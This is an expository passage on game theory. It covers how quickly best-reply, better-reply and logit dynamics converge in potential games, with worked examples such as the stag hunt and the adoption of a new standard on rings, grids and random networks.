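Best replies can take more or fewer moves to reach an equilibrium when the definition of equilibrium is more demanding. Anagnostides and colleagues construct potential games in which best replies reach a Nash equilibrium in polynomially many moves but need exponentially many to reach a perfect equilibrium. They also construct games with the opposite pattern. The small mistakes that perfect equilibria allow for can make best replies follow a different path.

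### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

In the 12-player game, player 3 switches to raise its payoff from 40 to 41. If players ignored gains below 5%, player 3 would not switch, and play would stop after four moves instead of 14. In larger games the gain from the corresponding move is still 1, but with 84 players the payoff is in the billions. The construction relies on players responding to gains that real people would hardly notice.

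Chien and Sinclair proved in 2007 that a tolerance of this kind guarantees fast convergence in congestion games where all players have the same options and adding one user multiplies a resource's delay by at most a fixed factor α. Players move only if they can cut their delay by at least a fraction ε. In the simplest version, the willing player who would save the most time moves next.

The proof shows that every move then lowers Rosenthal's potential Φ by at least a share ε/(nα). Φ falls by exactly the delay the mover saves. As long as extra users never shorten delays, Φ is at most the total delay, so the longest delay among the n players is at least Φ/n. If the player with that delay is willing to move, the actual mover saves at least as much as that player would, which is at least ε·Φ/n. If not, then even copying the mover's new choice would not help that player enough. Copying would give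 them a delay at most α times the mover's new one, so the mover's old delay was at least 1/α of the longest, and the move saves at least ε·Φ/(nα).

On road A of the earlier example, delay doubles when a second car arrives, so α is 2. With ten drivers on roads like these and a tolerance of 10%, each move lowers the potential by at least 0.5%, so the potential at least halves every 139 moves. Chien and Sinclair also prove polynomial bounds for other orders of moves, as long as nobody has to wait indefinitely for a turn.

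The copying step needs players with the same options. Skopalik and Vöcking showed in 2008 that tolerance does not make the problem easier in general congestion games, where finding a profile in which nobody can cut their delay by some chosen factor is PLS-complete, however large the factor. No fast general method is known even if players move only when they can cut their delay to a hundredth of its current value. The result allows delays that jump steeply, and the problem is easier when delays rise more gently. For delays that grow linearly with the number of users, Caragiannis, Fanelli, Gravin and Skopalik gave a fast algorithm in 2011 that finds a short sequence of best replies to a profile where nobody can cut their delay by much more than half. The algorithm chooses who moves, so players who revise in random order need not follow that sequence.

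### Small random changes to the weights

FLIP usually finishes quickly in practice. Spielman and Teng developed smoothed analysis to explain a similar gap between theory and practice for the simplex algorithm, the standard method for linear programming. Smoothed analysis measures how long an algorithm takes when an opponent chooses the worst possible input and that input is then changed slightly at random.

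For the party affiliation game, Chen and colleagues draw each weight independently from its own distribution between −1 and 1. The opponent chooses these distributions, but no probability density may exceed φ. At φ = 1/2 every weight is uniformly random, and a large φ lets the opponent fix the weights almost exactly.

Noise in the weights disrupts the waiting in the 12-player game. If the link between players 2 and 3 weighs 42 instead of 40, player 3 gains by switching as soon as player 2 has, without waiting for B. If the link weighs 38, player 3 does not switch even after B has moved, and play stops after four moves. The larger games need such exact ties at every level, among weights that differ by factors of billions.

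The general argument is that every move probably gains at least some minimum amount. A mover's gain is the sum of the weights of their links, each with a plus or minus sign, and the chance that such a sum lies between 0 and a small number ε is at most φε. Take 1,000 players with ten links each and φ = 1/2. Each player has 2^10 possible patterns of signs, so there are about a million possible gains. The chance that any of them lies between 0 and 10^−8 is at most about 0.5%. If none does, every move raises the cut by more than 10^−8, and since the cut can rise by at most 10,000 in total, play stops within a trillion moves. Elsässer and Tscheuschner used this idea to prove a polynomial bound for networks in which nobody has more than about log n links.

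With hundreds of links per player there are too many patterns, and the proofs have to consider many moves together. If a player moves twice, adding the two gains cancels every link except those to people who moved an odd number of times in between. Etscheid and Röglin showed that any 5n consecutive moves contain a stretch with enough independent sums of this kind that they are very unlikely to all be tiny. Their bound is φ·n^(c·log n) moves for some constant c, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Chen and colleagues leave some moves in the sequence out of the analysis and reduce the bound to φ·n^(c·√(log n)). The exponent then doubles only when the number of players rises from, say, 100 to 100 million. Their bound holds for any order of moves, and they extend it to other problems in which pairs of two-way choices determine the score.

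Polynomial bounds exist for some networks. Angel, Bubeck and colleagues (2016), in *Local max-cut in smoothed polynomial time*, proved one for complete graphs, in which every player is linked to every other. Bibak, Carlson and Chandrasekaran later lowered it to about φ·n^7.83. For 100 players that is still more than 10^15 moves, so the bound rules out exponential growth but does not explain why play usually stops after so few moves. Schwartzman (2023), in *Local Max-Cut on Sparse Graphs*, proved one for networks that are sparse throughout, including planar ones, even if a few players have very many links.

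The result for complete graphs does not automatically extend to graphs with missing links. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (Giannakopoulos, Grosz and Melissourgos, 2022) points out that treating a missing link as a link of weight zero works only in worst-case analysis. In the smoothed model, the noise would also give the missing links random weights, which would change the game.

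Schwartzman calls proving a polynomial smoothed bound for all networks a major open problem. Michel and Scott still listed it as open in September 2024, and no proof seems to have appeared by late 2026.

Smoothing does not make every version of the process fast. Michel and Scott let groups of up to three players switch together whenever that enlarges the cut. Even if all weights and starting sides are random, some sequences of these moves have length exponential in √n. Always taking the largest improvement avoids these sequences in this example, because they include joint switches where moving just one of the three players would have enlarged the cut more. Whether that rule avoids exponentially long sequences in every network is unknown.

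### Better replies against best replies

When players have more than two actions, better replies can take far longer than best replies. Suppose one driver, alone on the roads, makes a trip with 20 stages and chooses between a fast and a slow lane at each. The slow lane adds a delay of 1 at the first stage, 2 at the second, 4 at the third, and keeps doubling. Every combination of lanes has a different total delay, from 0 to 1,048,575. A driver who starts in all the slow lanes and accepts any improvement might reduce the delay by only 1 at each revision, which takes 1,048,575 moves, while the best reply takes one. Choosing one lane at each stage satisfies the matroid condition, so the polynomial bound for best replies in matroid games does not extend to better replies. Taking that many moves requires exceptionally unlucky choices, though. A driver who picks at random among all improvements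 needs about 14 moves on average.

Best replies can also be the slower rule. Suppose player 1 in the 12-player game has a third action, abstaining, which gives a payoff of 57. That is more than player 1's starting payoff of 56 but less than the 64 from switching sides. While player 1 abstains, player 1's links add nothing to anyone's payoff. Add a player D who can say yes or no and starts with no. If player 1 abstains and D says yes, both receive an extra 1,000. The game still has an exact potential, equal to the cut among the players taking part, plus 57 if player 1 abstains and another 1,000 if D also says yes.

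Under best replies player 1 switches sides, and all 14 moves follow. Under better replies player 1 may abstain instead, and if D then says yes before player 1 moves again, play stops after two moves. With the same addition to the 84-player game, and the payoff for abstaining scaled to match, best replies take 354,290 moves while better replies can take two. If player 1 picks at random between the two improvements and a random draw decides who moves next, play takes the short route one time in four and otherwise goes through the whole sequence, so random better replies are still exponentially slow on average.

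## Stag or hare: where the logit rule settles in the long run

Better-reply and best-reply dynamics stop at the first equilibrium they reach, so in a game with several equilibria, the starting profile and the order of moves determine where play ends. Under the logit rule, players occasionally choose an action with a lower payoff, and these choices move play from one equilibrium to another. In games with an exact potential, a short formula gives the long-run share of time that play spends at each profile. The equilibrium with the largest share need not be the one with the highest payoffs.

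### Two hunters

Two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets a payoff of 4. A hunter who chooses hare always gets 3, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Stag-stag and hare-hare are both strict equilibria. A hunter who switches alone loses 1 at stag-stag and 3 at hare-hare. Under better or best replies, play that starts at either equilibrium stays there. If the hunters start on different animals, the one who revises first joins the other, so the two equilibria are equally likely.

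The game has an exact potential, equal to 1 when both hunters choose stag, 3 when both choose hare, and 0 when they choose differently. If both are hunting stag and one switches to hare, that hunter's payoff falls from 4 to 3 and the potential falls from 1 to 0. If only one is hunting stag and switches to hare, that hunter gains 3 and the potential rises from 0 to 3.

### The long-run shares

Take two profiles x and y that differ only in one player's action. The chance that play goes from x to y in one round is the chance of drawing that player, times exp(β × payoff at y), divided by the sum of such exponentials over the player's actions. The chance of going back has the same first factor and the same sum, because the other players do the same thing in both profiles. In the ratio of the two chances, only the exponentials remain:

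chance of x to y ÷ chance of y to x = exp(β·[payoff at y − payoff at x]) = exp(β·[Φ(y) − Φ(x)]).

Now suppose that play is at each profile with a probability proportional to exp(βΦ). If a move from x to y is ten times as likely as the reverse move, then y is also ten times as likely as x, so play crosses between them equally often in both directions. This is detailed balance. If it holds for every pair of neighbouring profiles, no profile gains or loses probability from one round to the next. Therefore

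long-run share of x = exp(β·Φ(x)) ÷ [sum of exp(β·Φ(y)) over all profiles y].

The economist Lawrence Blume brought this formula from physics into game theory in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (1993), where the potential takes the place of energy.

At β = 1 the exponentials for the hunters are 2.718 at stag-stag, 20.086 at hare-hare and 1 at each of the other two profiles. They add up to 24.80, so hare-hare has a share of 0.81 and stag-stag 0.11. At β = 2 hare-hare has a share of 0.98 and stag-stag 0.02. At this β, about once in 940 rounds, play moves from stag-stag to the profile where only the second hunter has switched to hare, and it moves back equally often.

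Logit play spends nearly all its time at hare-hare, even though each hunter gets 3 there and 4 at stag-stag. The potential reflects what a hunter loses by switching alone, and that loss is larger at hare-hare. If hare paid h, the potential would be 4 − h at stag-stag and h at hare-hare, so logit play would favour stag when h is below 2 and hare when h is above 2. The payoff ranking is the same for every h between 0 and 4, and so are the better and best replies. The long-run outcome under logit play therefore depends on payoff sizes that the better-reply and best-reply rules don't use.

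In two-by-two games like this one, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called an equilibrium risk dominant if a player who switches alone loses more there than at the other equilibrium. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either animal expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare.

Noise can make up a little of the loss. *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2010) shows that in two-by-two coordination games, under some conditions, the players' total payoff averages more in the long run than at the worst equilibrium. For the hunters this happens when exp(β) is above 3, or β above about 1.1, because the gains from occasional spells at stag-stag then outweigh the losses from rounds in which the hunters choose differently. The total never averages more than about 6.03, against 6 at hare-hare and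 8 at stag-stag.

### Sharper selection takes longer

At β = 2, a hunter who revises at stag-stag switches to hare with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(2)), or about 0.12, so the first switch takes 8.4 revisions on average. Play is then about equally likely to go on to hare-hare or return to stag-stag, depending on who revises next. Reaching hare-hare takes nearly two such attempts, or about 18 revisions, on average. In the other direction, a hunter who revises at hare-hare chooses stag only about once in 404 revisions. More than half of these attempts fail, because the lone stag hunter gains 3 by returning to hare, while the other hunter would gain only 1 by joining the stag hunt and is a little less likely to switch when drawn. Reaching stag-stag takes about 865 revisions on average.

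The table's last column gives the number of rounds, starting from stag-stag, until the expected potential is within 0.1 of its maximum of 3.

| β | Share of stag-stag | Share of hare-hare | Rounds from stag-stag to hare-hare | Rounds back | Mixing time | Rounds to within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.110 | 0.810 | 8.7 | 51 | 8 | never |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.977 | 18 | 865 | 23 | 61 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.997 | 43 | 16,613 | 59 | 129 |
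| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | 112 | 328,494 | 155 | 335 |

A higher β concentrates play on hare-hare but also makes hunters slower to leave stag-stag. Moving from stag-stag to hare-hare takes about 3 + 2·exp(β) rounds. At β = 1 play moves quickly, but the expected potential never rises above 2.54. Among the values in the table, play reaches the target soonest at β = 2 and takes longer at higher values.

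At β = 10 the long-run share of hare-hare differs from 1 by about two billionths, but reaching hare-hare from stag-stag takes about 44,000 rounds on average. If the hunters start at stag-stag and play 1,000 rounds, the chance that they never reach hare-hare is about 98%. The long-run share therefore poorly predicts what anyone would observe over that time, and the delay benefits the hunters.

### Adding up waste

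The formula for the shares requires an exact potential. In games without one, economists find where logit play settles by asking which profiles keep a positive long-run share as the noise vanishes. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, credits Dean Foster and Peyton Young with introducing this idea, called stochastic stability, in 1990.

*The logit-response dynamics* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2010) gives a test that works for any finite game. It uses waste, the payoff a reviser gives up by not choosing a best reply, because at large β a move's probability is roughly exp(−β × waste). If several players revise together, the waste of the joint move is the sum of their wastes, each measured against the others' current actions.

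A revision tree for a profile has one arrow out of every other profile, arranged so that following the arrows always leads to that profile. Each arrow must be a move that can happen in one round. The tree's waste is the sum of the wastes of its arrows. A profile's stochastic potential is the lowest waste of any of its revision trees, and the stochastically stable profiles are those with the lowest stochastic potential.

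When one hunter revises at a time, the lowest-waste tree for hare-hare has a total waste of 1, because a hunter must leave stag-stag at that waste and best replies then lead to hare-hare. The lowest-waste tree for stag-stag has a total waste of 3, because a hunter must leave hare-hare. The lowest-waste trees for the other two profiles include both departures, for a total of 4. Hare-hare therefore has the lowest stochastic potential and is the only stochastically stable profile.

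The test works because a profile's long-run share in any Markov chain is proportional to a sum over all its trees, each contributing the product of its arrows' probabilities. When noise is small, each product is roughly exp(−β × the tree's waste), so the tree with the least waste makes up most of the sum. Differences in stochastic potential also give the profiles' relative shares. Stag-stag's potential is 2 higher than hare-hare's, so at β = 2 its share should be about exp(−4), or 0.018, times that of hare-hare, which agrees with the table.

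Which equilibrium is selected in the long run depends on how the probability of a mistake varies with the payoff lost by making it. In what Blume calls the mistakes model, a revising player errs with the same small probability regardless of the loss. With only two hunters, one mistake is enough to leave either equilibrium, so both get the same long-run share. In large populations, the number of mistakes needed can differ between equilibria, so the mistakes model can favour one of them.

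### When both hunters may revise at once

The formula for the shares also assumes that only one player revises per round. If both hunters revise in every round, each responds to what the other did last, so hunters who chose different animals tend to swap choices and mismatch again. At β = 2, the two mismatched profiles then take up 4% of the rounds in total, instead of 0.5%. The share of stag-stag drops from 1.8% to 0.04%, and that of hare-hare from 97.7% to 96.0%.

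The average number of hare hunters stays exactly the same, at 1.96. This follows from a general result that Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012) prove in *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games*. They study networks in which each link is a two-player game with an exact potential. If the players can be split into two groups with links only between the groups, the expected number of players using an action is the same whether one player or everyone revises each round. Two hunters are the simplest such network. In other networks the two expected numbers can differ, by an amount that depends on β and on how far the network is from splitting this way.

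Hare-hare remains stochastically stable in the stag hunt under any rule about who may revise. Moving both hunters from stag-stag to hare-hare in one step wastes 2, while moving one hunter and letting the other follow wastes only 1. *Robust stochastic stability* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2015) shows that the state with the highest potential is stochastically stable under every such rule if the game is symmetric, each player has two actions, and an action becomes more attractive as more of the other players choose it.

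Other games with an exact potential lack this robustness. *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2016) gives an example in which two players each choose A or B. Both receive 0 if both choose B, and both receive 1 otherwise. B-B is not an equilibrium, since either player would gain by switching to A. When one player revises at a time, the long-run share of B-B vanishes as β grows.

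At A-A, however, each player is indifferent between A and B. If both revise together, both may choose B, and neither choice adds any waste in the calculation above. So B-B is stochastically stable. If each round is equally likely to have only the first player, only the second player or both revise, B-B keeps a long-run share of 1/33 as the noise vanishes.

This example contradicts a theorem in the 2010 paper that logit play converges to Nash equilibria in all best-response potential games. In these games, no cycle of best replies contains a strict improvement, and they include every game with an exact potential. The proof works only if every best reply is unique, a condition the theorem left out. In their 2016 note, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer correct the theorem and show that a weaker condition is enough: every pure equilibrium must be strict.

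Their new theorem covers any game that is weakly acyclic under best replies, meaning that from every profile some sequence of best replies leads to a strict equilibrium. In such a game, if each player has some chance of being the only one to revise, all the stochastically stable profiles are strict equilibria. The proof starts with a least-waste revision tree rooted at a profile that is not a strict equilibrium, and follows best replies from that profile to a strict equilibrium. It replaces the arrows along the way with these best replies, which have zero waste, and deletes the arrow that left the strict equilibrium, which must have had positive waste. The new tree is rooted at the strict equilibrium and has less total waste than the old one.

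The theorem does not determine which strict equilibrium logit play favours, and it applies only to games with a route out of every cycle. The note gives a three-by-three game with one strict equilibrium and four that are not strict, among which best replies can cycle forever. Leaving the cycle means giving up x in payoff, and leaving the strict equilibrium means giving up y. If x is larger, play spends nearly all its time in the cycle. If y is larger, it settles at the strict equilibrium.

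### When the players' stakes differ

When any player switches strategy, an exact potential changes by that player's full payoff gain. If the potential instead changes by a different fraction of the gain for each player, the logit rule may not settle on the outcome with the highest potential.

Two partners each choose between projects X and Y. The value of their work is 5 if both choose Y and 4 if both choose X. It is 2 if the first chooses Y and the second X, and 0 if the first chooses X and the second Y. If each partner receives the full value, that value is an exact potential for the game. Under the logit rule with β = 4, the partners then spend 98% of the time at Y-Y in the long run.

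Now suppose the second partner receives only half the value. No better reply changes, and both partners still earn most at Y-Y. But if the second partner alone leaves Y-Y, the value falls from 5 to 2 and that partner now loses only 1.5. Either partner loses 2 by leaving X-X alone, because the value falls by 2 if the first partner moves and by 4 if the second does, and the second bears only half the fall. The least wasteful tree for X-X therefore wastes 1.5, and the one for Y-Y wastes 2. At β = 4, play spends 79% of its time at X-X and 21% at Y-Y.

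Halving a player's payoffs has the same effect on their logit choices as halving their β. So even in a game with an exact potential, play can settle away from the potential's maximum if some players are noisier than others.

The abstract of the 2010 paper reports this failure for games without an exact potential in general. The 2016 note adds that with a generalised ordinal potential, which only has to rise when a player gains by changing action, logit play may not settle at Nash equilibria, though it does if all pure equilibria are strict. *Log-linear dynamics and local potential* shows that selection still works in some games without an exact potential. In these games, the profile that maximises a looser kind of potential is stochastically stable if a player's gain from a higher action grows as the others choose higher actions. The paper also gives an example where the result fails without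 this condition.

### How fast logit play mixes in general

Auletta and colleagues, in their paper on convergence to equilibrium, bound the mixing time of every game with an exact potential. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest potential. With n players who have at most m actions each, the mixing time is at most

2mn · exp(βR) · (log 4 + βR + n·log m).

For the hunters at β = 2, R is 3 and the bound is about 28,000 rounds, while the true mixing time is 23. The bound is so much larger because it must also hold for games with far worse obstacles. If the potential is highest at two distant profiles and lower by R everywhere else, play must cross a valley of depth R between them, and the mixing time grows like exp(βR).

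For large β, a more exact measure is the drop in potential that play cannot avoid. For any two profiles, take the path from the one with lower potential to the one with higher potential, or between them if they are equal, on which the potential falls least below its starting value. Let ζ be the largest such fall over all pairs. Auletta and colleagues prove that if ζ is above zero, the mixing time grows like exp(βζ), up to a correction to the exponent that becomes negligible as β grows. In the hunters' game, the potential must drop by 1 on the way from stag-stag to hare-hare, so ζ is 1, and for large β each extra unit of β multiplies the mixing time by about 2.7. The much slower return from hare-hare hardly matters, because in the long run play spends only a tiny share of its time at stag-stag.

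At the other extreme, if β is small enough, logit play mixes in about n·log n rounds, roughly the time it takes for everyone to get a turn. This requires β times n times the largest change in potential from a single move to stay below some constant smaller than 1. For the hunters, this means β below 1/6, where the long-run share of hare-hare is at most 34%, against 25% for purely random choices. So the guarantee covers only noise levels at which logit play barely favors one equilibrium over the other.

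Precision and speed need not conflict if every player has a dominant strategy, an action at least as good as any other whatever the other players do. Auletta and colleagues prove a bound on the convergence time of such games, of order mⁿ·n·log n rounds, that does not depend on β. This is because a revising player picks the dominant action with probability at least 1/m, however large β is.

The proof runs two copies of the game from different starting profiles. Each round, it draws the same player to revise in both copies and makes the two choices match as often as possible. Within about 2n·log n rounds, everyone has probably revised at least once, and with probability at least 1/mⁿ every player's latest choice was the dominant action in both copies. If so, the copies are at the same profile and stay together. After about mⁿ such stretches of rounds, the copies have very likely met, and once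 they have, the starting profile no longer matters.

The factor mⁿ can be large, and in general it can't be reduced much. Suppose everyone receives 0 when all players choose action 0, and −1 otherwise. Action 0 is dominant, but a player's choice affects the payoff only when everyone else has already chosen 0. Until then players choose uniformly at random, and when β is large the mixing time is at least (mⁿ − 1) ÷ (4(m − 1)). With two actions, that is at least about 256 rounds for ten players and 262,000 for twenty.

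### Reaching the highest potential in finite time

At low β, play mixes quickly, but its long-run shares include many bad profiles, so fast mixing does not guarantee a good outcome. Maddux and colleagues bound the number of rounds until the expected potential is within ε of its maximum. Their bound holds for any exact potential game in which every player has at least four actions and all payoffs and potentials lie between 0 and 1. The proof needs the four-action condition to bound a constant that measures how fast the starting profile stops affecting play, so the theorem does not cover the two hunters, who have only two actions each.

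They choose β first. It has to be large enough that the long-run shares put the expected potential within ε/2 of its maximum. Let Δ be the gap between the highest potential and the next highest. If Δ is larger than ε and one profile alone has the highest potential, then with A actions and N players it is enough that

β = (1/Δ) · log[(Aᴺ − 1)(4/ε − 1)].

There are Aᴺ − 1 other profiles, and together they can take a lot of the time even if each has a small share, so β must rise with the number of players. The second step bounds how long play takes to come close to those shares. The total number of rounds is

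(25·N²·A⁵ ÷ 16π²) · exp(4β) · (log log Aᴺ + log β + 2·log(4/ε)).

With two players, four actions, Δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, β is about 12.7 and the bound is about 10²⁶ rounds. With ten players it is about 10⁶⁶. These numbers are useless as forecasts for any particular game. The bound is an advance because it grows only as a power of 1/ε when Δ and everything else that determines β are fixed, while earlier bounds for narrower classes of games grew exponentially in 1/ε. Maddux and colleagues also simulated two-player games with ten actions each, and logit play took longer as Δ or ε became smaller, as the bound predicts. They leave open how close the bound is to the true worst case.

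The waiting time's exponential growth with the number of players cannot be avoided altogether unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms. Any function of the profile can serve as a potential if every player receives its value as a payoff. A rule that always found a nearly maximal potential within a polynomial number of rounds would therefore solve hard optimisation problems, such as finding a cut close to the largest in the party affiliation game. Better-reply dynamics avoid this obstacle because they only have to reach some equilibrium, which may be a poor one.

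The guarantee still holds if players observe payoffs with small errors, or if the rule compares only two actions per revision. If the players are interchangeable, so that payoffs depend only on how many choose each action, there are far fewer cases to distinguish. For example, ten players with four actions each have 1,048,576 profiles but only 286 headcounts. For a slightly modified logit rule in such games, Maddux and colleagues prove a bound that grows only polynomially with the number of players.

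## Adopting a new standard: how fast noisy best replies change a large population

In the stag hunt, one hunter could move play out of either equilibrium by choosing an action that lowered their own payoff. In a population of thousands that has settled on one standard, such as a file format, one person switching changes almost nothing. A better standard may therefore have trouble getting started.

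Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, model this with a population of N people who all start on the old standard. Two people who meet each get 1 if both use the old standard, 1 + α if both use the new one, and 0 if they differ. The number α is the payoff gain of the new standard. If a share x of the population uses the new standard, it pays (1 + α)x on average and the old one pays 1 − x. Each round one randomly drawn person revises by the logit rule and chooses the new standard with probability

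f(x) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(β·(1 − (2 + α)x))].

At the start x is 0, and this probability is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β)), which Kreindler and Young call the initial error rate. It is 5% when β is 2.94 and 1% when β is 4.60. Each person revises once every N rounds on average, so waiting times below are in revisions per person.

For any positive α, the profile in which everyone uses the new standard has the highest potential, and at low noise it has the largest long-run share. The common objection is that reaching it would take longer than a lifetime. If α is 1, the new standard gives a higher payoff only once a third of the population uses it. The first adopter gives up a payoff of 1, and each later one gives up a little less, until the loss reaches zero at N/3 adopters. These losses add up to N/6, so as the noise vanishes the waiting time grows like exp(βN/6), which is exponential in the size of the population.

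### How noise removes the trap

The person drawn to revise is already using the new standard with probability x and chooses it with probability f(x). The expected change in the number of users per round is therefore f(x) − x. In a large population the random ups and downs mostly cancel out, and the share follows the equation

rate of change of x = f(x) − x, per revision per person.

Sandholm states the theorem behind this step in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. Over any fixed period, a large enough population stays as close as one likes to the solution of the equation, with probability near one. The theorem does not extend to an infinite horizon, because a population of logit players eventually visits every state.

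The share stops moving where f(x) = x. Because f is S-shaped, it usually crosses the diagonal either once or three times. With α = 1 and an initial error rate of 1%, it crosses at 1.2%, 25.6% and almost 100%. The population settles at about 1.2% and can escape only if chance carries it past 25.6%. With 100 people, escape takes hundreds of millions of revisions per person, and every ten extra people multiply the wait by about five. With an error rate of 5%, the two lower crossings disappear and the curve lies above the diagonal until x reaches 99.7%, so on average the share rises to that level.

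The critical case is a curve that just touches the diagonal, where f(x) = x and the slope of f is 1. The slope is (2 + α)·β·f·(1 − f). If the two standards are equally good, the steepest point is at x = ½, where the slope is β/2. So when β is at most 2, which means an initial error rate of at least 12%, the curve never crosses the diagonal three times, and any positive payoff gain is enough. For larger β, Kreindler and Young prove that adoption is fast if

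α > [exp(β − 1) + 4 − e] ÷ β − 2.

Adoption is "fast" here if the expected wait until half the population has adopted stays below a limit that does not depend on N. The touching condition gives the exact threshold, and the formula gives a slightly higher value.

| Initial error rate | β | True threshold for the payoff gain | Kreindler and Young's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2.00 | 0% | 0% |
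| 10% | 2.20 | 5% | 9% |
| 5% | 2.94 | 74% | 81% |
| 2% | 3.89 | 290% | 296% |
| 1% | 4.60 | 615% | 620% |

The threshold rises steeply as people make fewer errors. If people err 1% of the time at the start, a new standard must be about seven times as good as the old one to spread quickly by this route.

Above the threshold the waits are short. Solving the equation for an initial error rate of 5% gives these numbers of revisions per person:

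| Payoff gain | Until half have adopted | Until 99% have adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 | 35 |
| 100% | 13 | 17 |
| 150% | 6.5 | 11 |

Most of the wait comes early. With a payoff gain of 100%, when 12% of people have adopted, a reviser chooses the new standard with probability 13.2%, so the share rises by only 1.2 percentage points per revision per person. Kreindler and Young show that as the gain falls toward the threshold of 74%, the wait grows like one over the square root of the distance between them, so cutting that distance to a quarter roughly doubles the wait. At a gain of 75%, reaching half the population takes about 80 revisions per person. Kreindler and Young's calculations also suggest that finite populations are a little quicker than the equation predicts, probably because random swings help them through the slow early stage.

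The errors can reflect differences in taste. Suppose each person has a fixed private taste for each standard, drawn from the Gumbel distribution that gives the logit formula. A large population then moves as if everyone were using the logit rule. If the old standard is worth 1, an initial error rate of 5% corresponds to tastes with a standard deviation of about 0.44.

### Seeing only a few other people

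A reviser in this model has to know what share of the whole population uses each standard. Kreindler and Young also consider people who apply the logit rule to a random sample of k others, and find that adoption is faster with this more limited information.

Suppose the payoff gain is 100%, the initial error rate is 1% and each reviser samples three people. When 10% of the population has adopted, someone who knows the true share chooses the new standard with probability 4%. Among revisers who rely on a sample, 24% see exactly one adopter. In their sample the new standard pays 2 × ⅓ and the old one pays ⅔, so they are indifferent and half of them adopt. Another 3% see two or three adopters and nearly always adopt. Overall, about 16% of revisers who sample choose the new standard. A sample with too many adopters raises the chance of adoption much more than one with too few lowers it, because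 the chance at the true share is already close to zero.

This removes the trap. Under the sampling rule, half the population adopts the new standard within about seven revisions per person. At the same noise level, 200 fully informed people would need more than 10¹⁵ revisions each.

Kreindler and Young prove that with samples of three or more, adoption is fast if α exceeds either their formula for full information or k − 2. The second condition does not involve β, because when α is above k − 2, a single adopter in the sample makes the new standard the best reply, however rare errors are. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* sharpens this result by showing that there is a single resting point at every noise level exactly when α is at least k − 2. If α is smaller, three appear once the noise is low enough. With samples of one or two there is always just one. The condition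 is therefore easier to meet with small samples, since people who look at ten others need a gain of 800%.

Sampling can also determine which of three standards a population adopts. The same paper examines a game with three strict equilibria. With full information, best replies can lead to any of them, depending on where the population starts. When people sample two others and choose by the logit rule, at the noise level the paper uses, every path leads to the neighbourhood of the same equilibrium.

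### Rings and close-knit groups

The results so far assume that anyone can meet anyone. People who deal only with a few neighbours can adopt a new standard quickly even when errors are rare, as Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 for people placed around a ring. In his model, a person revising their choice errs with a fixed probability, but the logit rule works in much the same way.

Suppose people are arranged in a ring and each deals only with the two people next to them, the payoff gain is 100%, and the initial error rate is 1%. For a reviser with one adopting neighbour, the new standard is worth 2 × ½ and the old one ½, so the reviser adopts with probability 91%. A lone adopter will probably return to the old standard at their next revision, but one of the two neighbours often revises first and adopts too. Two adjacent adopters support each other, and their block tends to grow at both ends.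 About 60% of lone adopters start a block that lasts. New blocks appear all around the ring at once, so by a rough estimate half the ring adopts within a dozen revisions per person, whether it has a hundred members or a million.

Peyton Young extended the argument to networks made of small close-knit groups, whose members deal mainly with each other. Suppose each group has four members, and each member deals with the other three and one outsider. With the same payoffs and noise, a member who revises adopts with probability 1% if no other member has adopted, 24% if one has, 91% if two have and 99.7% if all three have. Even if the outsiders never adopt, the whole group takes about 100 revisions per member on average to switch, and its members then rarely go back. Groups switch in parallel, so the time the population takes hardly depends on the number of groups.

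### Well-connected networks

Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, ask which networks allow this. They let the noise vanish, add up payoffs over all of a person's contacts, and find the barrier that the population has to cross. To do so, they consider people adopting one at a time in some order. At each stage, they count the links between adopters and non-adopters and, for each adopter, subtract α/(2 + α) times that person's number of links. Each order has a highest value, and the barrier is the lowest of these across all orders. They repeat the calculation for every part of the network that might be the last to adopt and take the largest result. The waiting time grows exponentially in β times this largest barrier.

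With a payoff gain of 100%, the credit is one third of a link for each link an adopter has. The barrier is the highest value that outside links minus credit reaches as adoption spreads. On a ring of 30 people, a block of adopters always has two links to the outside, so this value peaks at 2 − ⅔ = 1⅓ with the first adopter and falls from then on. If all 30 people deal with each other, it peaks at ten adopters, who have 200 links to the other 20 and a credit of only about 97, so the barrier is about 103.

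The arrangement of contacts, rather than their number, makes the difference. On a square grid, where everyone has four contacts, the barrier stays below a fixed limit for any positive payoff gain, however large the grid. If each person instead has four contacts chosen at random from the whole population, the barrier grows in proportion to the population as long as the gain is below 200%. Any moderately sized group in such a network has links to the outside in proportion to its size, so adopters never form a block with a short border. The threshold for k random contacts is α = k − 2, as it is for samples of k people, because above it one adopting contact makes the new standard the best reply.

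Montanari and Saberi explain the speed of adoption on a grid with a comparison to physics. Without noise, a block of adopters can fill out the rectangle around it but cannot grow beyond that, because each person outside has at most one adopting neighbour and needs two. If someone next to an edge of the rectangle adopts by error, the people beside them along that edge then have two adopting neighbours, so the whole row can adopt without further errors. Once a block passes a certain fixed size, it grows faster than it erodes and spreads through the grid.

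Adding a few distant links to a grid can destroy this advantage. If the chance of a link falls off slowly enough with distance, the barrier again grows in proportion to the population. If it falls off faster, the new standard spreads through most of the network, but small, tightly linked pockets delay the final stage. Kreindler and Young note that diseases, by contrast, tend to spread quickly through well-connected networks. One infected contact can be enough to pass on a disease, whereas a person who follows the majority of their contacts adopts the new standard only after several of them have.

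### Mixing on a ring and in a fully linked group

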